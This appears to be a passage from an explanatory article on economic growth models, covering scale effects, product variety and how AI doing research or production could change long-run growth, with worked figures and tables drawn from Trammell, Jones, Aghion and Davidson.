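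### Steeply diminishing returns as a way out

Young's model is the exception because returns diminish steeply within each product line. Once a firm has covered its fixed cost, progress rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers, so moving researchers from abandoned products to the remaining ones would achieve very little. A small σ has a similar effect in the compact model. With σ at 0.1, halving the number of products raises quality growth only from 1% to 1.07%, and making up the lost variety takes more than 300 years.

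Trammell finds part of this reasonable, since no research team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. But that example only shows a limit at extreme speeds. Escaping the objection requires returns to diminish steeply at ordinary levels of research, an assumption Trammell calls "empirically questionable".

It also leaves little scale effect for the growing range of products to remove. With σ at 0.1 and a fixed number of products, ten times as many researchers would raise quality growth only from 1% to 1.26%. The figures for computer chips raise the same problem. If past improvements do not make further ones harder, an 18-fold rise in researchers that did not speed up growth means σ is close to zero, and growth would have stayed steady with or without new products. If σ is well above zero, chips have become harder to improve, and only a fresh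 start of the kind Aghion and colleagues describe can keep growth going without a continual rise in the number of researchers.

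## What would happen to growth if AI did the research?

Computers may soon be able to supply more research labor than people do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, calculate that with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. If that pace continued and all of the computing power went into research, people and machines together would equal ten times the present research workforce in less than three years.

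### Ten times the labor

Suppose AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in the effective workforce, in both research and production. In all the models, ten times as many workers make ten times as many goods, but the effect of the extra researchers differs. As described earlier, they lead to permanent growth of 20% a year in Romer's model and a one-time improvement in technology by a factor of 2.15 in Jones's.

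In the second-generation model, the number of products also rises tenfold, so quality keeps improving at 1.67% a year. With θ at 4, the wider choice of products raises income by the same factor of 2.15.

This could happen even if AI did only research and made no goods. The market would be no larger, but creating and improving a product would cost a tenth as much, so the same spending could support ten times as many products.

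Growth does rise while the number of researchers grows faster than the number of products. A new drug still needs clinical trials and a new car needs a factory, so the range of products might take years to catch up. Suppose the shortfall in products halves every ten years, and quality growth is proportional to research per product. Quality growth jumps to 16.7%, but falls to 3% after ten years and 2.2% after twenty. Products eventually become 74% better than they would otherwise have been. If the shortfall halves every two years, the gain is only 12%.

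If AI research capacity keeps growing, the number of products may never catch up, in which case the strong scale effect returns. For example, if capacity grows at 50% a year and the number of products at 20%, research per product rises by 25% a year, and the rate of quality growth doubles about every three years.

### Cheaper improvements or cheaper new products?

So far AI has made all research cheaper by the same proportion. It might instead help more with improving existing products, or more with creating new ones. In the camera model of Aghion and colleagues, this difference determines whether growth rises or falls. With their parameter values, an established firm that still has ideas improves its product at the rate

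γ = k · c_R/c_D

where c_R is the cost of creating a product, c_D is the cost of improving one, and k is a constant. Making products cheaper to create lowers γ for the same reason that a subsidy for new products does: more firms share the market, and each has less reason to improve what it sells. In the calibrated model γ is about 4.4% a year. Average quality grows at only 1.67%, because some firms run out of ideas and new products start below the average.

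Aghion and colleagues use the formula to study subsidies and make no claim about AI from it. But a fall in either cost changes γ exactly as a subsidy of the same size does, so the formula also gives a rough answer for AI:

| Effect of AI on costs | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|
| No change | 2% |
| Improving a product costs 10% less | 2.5% |
| Creating a product costs 10% less | 1.6% |
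| Both cost 10% less | 2% |
| Improving a product costs half as much | 6.4% |

The fourth row shows the tenfold example on a smaller scale. When both costs fall in the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, and so does growth.

The formula is too sensitive to trust for large changes. A 38% fall in the cost of creating products would stop quality growth, which is hard to believe. The model also limits how fast any product can improve, so making improvement cheaper would eventually stop adding to growth. It assumes that new products bring no wider benefits to technology. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that with such benefits, subsidies for creating products might raise growth.

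It isn't clear which cost AI will lower more. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that AI has so far helped firms grow mainly by speeding up product innovation, which can mean either a new product or a better version of an old one. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, speculate that once machines can quickly learn and copy existing technology, human researchers will work almost entirely on new products. They expect this to help growth, because new product lines would offset the diminishing returns in old ones. In the camera model, a shift toward new products could just as well slow growth by dividing the market among more products.

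### Faster replacement and weaker incentives

Aghion, Jones and Jones also describe how AI could slow growth by making innovations obsolete sooner. In their model, innovation takes two steps: a new general-purpose technology appears, and then people have to invent a product that uses it. AI speeds up only the first step. Work on replacing each product therefore starts sooner, so its inventor can expect less profit and fewer people do research. They conclude that as the first step becomes instantaneous, human research stops and growth falls to zero.

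This extreme result does not follow from their equations. If nobody did research, nobody would replace existing products, so a new product would earn profits indefinitely and research would be profitable again. When the first step takes no time, the equations reduce to the basic one-step model, in which people keep doing research. For some parameter values, growth slows as the first step speeds up, but it settles at a positive rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones add that if AI can also do the second step, growth can become explosive.

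Easier imitation might also weaken the incentive to innovate, a possibility that "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" discusses without a formal model. If AI helps firms reverse-engineer rivals' products, leading firms may at first innovate more to stay ahead. But if rivals can copy everything immediately, an innovator has little to gain. Firms might respond by keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, or by moving into new product lines with fewer competitors.

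Trammell and Korinek point out that many Schumpeterian models already treat capital as the only input to research, as if machines did all of it. Growth still doesn't explode in these models, because firms invest in an innovation only if they expect to stay ahead long enough to recover the cost. Adding research capacity does not remove this limit. So treating AI as extra researchers doesn't by itself imply faster growth in these models, though it does in Romer's.

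AI could also change what researchers choose to work on. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), discoveries come from combining existing ideas, and automation can lead researchers to combine ideas that are closer together. In a simulation, automating research with AI beyond a certain level makes knowledge grow more slowly.

### Machines that build more machines

A tenfold jump in labor happens once, but an economy could keep spending part of its output on more AI workers, and the extra output they produce would pay for even more. If machines can do all production, including making more machines, growth speeds up sharply whether or not research gets harder, though the scale-effects dispute affects how far the acceleration goes.

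Automating only research has a smaller effect on long-run growth in Jones's model. Research capacity then grows with output instead of population. If λ/(1−φ) is 1/3, Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With 1% population growth, that means 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Growth could be much faster for a while as the computing power used for research increases rapidly. The ratio λ/(1−φ) may also be higher for AI than for people, because the average ability of researchers falls as more people become researchers, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model.

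When machines work in both research and production, Jones's model can produce hyperbolic growth even if people still do some of the tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the condition for this in an economy where plentiful output from some tasks can partly make up for scarce output from others. If λ is 1, φ is −2, and machines do the same share of tasks in research and production, that share must exceed three-quarters. Above this threshold, each advance raises output enough to provide more than the machines needed to find the next one, while below it the extra machines are too few to offset the growing difficulty of research.

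Second-generation models allow two quite different outcomes, one for each possible response to the finding that most of these models imply far too many products. Trammell describes both outcomes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

One response is that returns to research diminish so steeply that no product can improve faster than some fixed rate, however many researchers work on it. If AI did only research, growth would rise to this limit and stay there. If AI also did all production, growth would keep rising, because machines would get steadily better at making more machines. But it would rise slowly. Suppose machines can at first increase their own number by 10% a year and their efficiency improves by 2% a year. The growth rate of the machine population then takes 35 years to reach 20%. In Jones's model with the same starting rates, with λ at 1, φ at −2 and a fixed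 share of the machines doing research, it takes 22 years, and the later steps come much sooner:

| Growth of the machine population | Years to reach it with a speed limit | Years to reach it in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 35 | 22 |
| 40% a year | 70 | 32 |
| 80% a year | 105 | 37 |
| Infinite | Never | 42 |

Even the slower path would transform the economy, since the machine population would grow roughly 150-fold in the first 35 years. The speed limit might also change. It may exist because researchers have to run some experiments one after another, and Trammell and Korinek note that better hardware could shorten that sequence. Growth might then still become explosive.

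The other response is to accept that the economy has always been extremely wasteful because it spreads researchers over far too many products. If so, AI researchers could bring very fast growth by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no cleverer or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible than a speed limit.

### More new products, slower measured growth

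GDP may be a poor guide to what happens after full automation. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, whose output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, so they are better off. But as they get enough food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls toward 1%.

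Second-generation models give a reason this could happen with AI. If AI speeds up the creation of new goods more than it adds to total research effort, each good gets less research and improves more slowly. People could then become much more prosperous while measured growth slowed. The usual formula for variety rules this out because it treats all products as equally good substitutes. Trammell's example instead assumes that the benefit people can get from any one good is limited.

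Trammell suggests that if machines eventually do everything, a natural central estimate for peak GDP growth is one million to ten million times today's rate, based on how fast an octopus can reproduce. His 50% range in that case runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. Overall, he puts even odds on growth never exceeding ten times its present rate.

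### The models behind the forecasts

Most forecasts of explosive growth from AI do not consider the second-generation account. Trammell lists studies from 2019 to 2025, including his own review with Korinek and work by the research group Epoch AI, that rely almost entirely on semi-endogenous models. Davidson's 2021 report considered both accounts and gave the semi-endogenous explanation for steady growth a probability of about 75%. Trammell also leans toward that explanation, but worries that forecasters have settled on it partly because Jones happens to be interested in AI and the long-term future.

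In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a semi-endogenous model with separate research sectors for software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks people now do in every sector. Automating 8% would double long-run growth.

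These thresholds are much lower than the three-quarters in the simpler model, mainly because returns to research have diminished more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

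A growing range of products would weaken this feedback if the extra AI researchers spread across new kinds of chips and software. But if most of them worked on a few general-purpose systems, research per product would rise, and the second-generation mechanism would do little to prevent explosive growth.

Davidson and colleagues' thresholds also depend on the assumption that plenty of output from automated tasks can make up for a shortage in other tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that tasks are "weak links", so the ones that machines can't yet do hold back the whole economy. A company that can write software instantly still has to wait for people to test it and train customers. In their baseline simulation, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without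 the acceleration.

This brake on growth depends on how many tasks still need people, not on how research effort turns into ideas, so it is separate from the scale-effects dispute and would slow growth in a second-generation economy too. Jones and Tonetti added new varieties of goods to their model and found that many of the predictions stayed the same.

Their figures are preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. They also calibrate the model to that history, so they would underestimate the effect if AI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter but find that fast enough automation of the remaining tasks can still produce explosive growth.

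According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and the economist Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. That is far more than the 4% total gain that Jones and Tonetti expect by 2040, but the estimate covers AI's effect on production, not what would happen if AI did the research.
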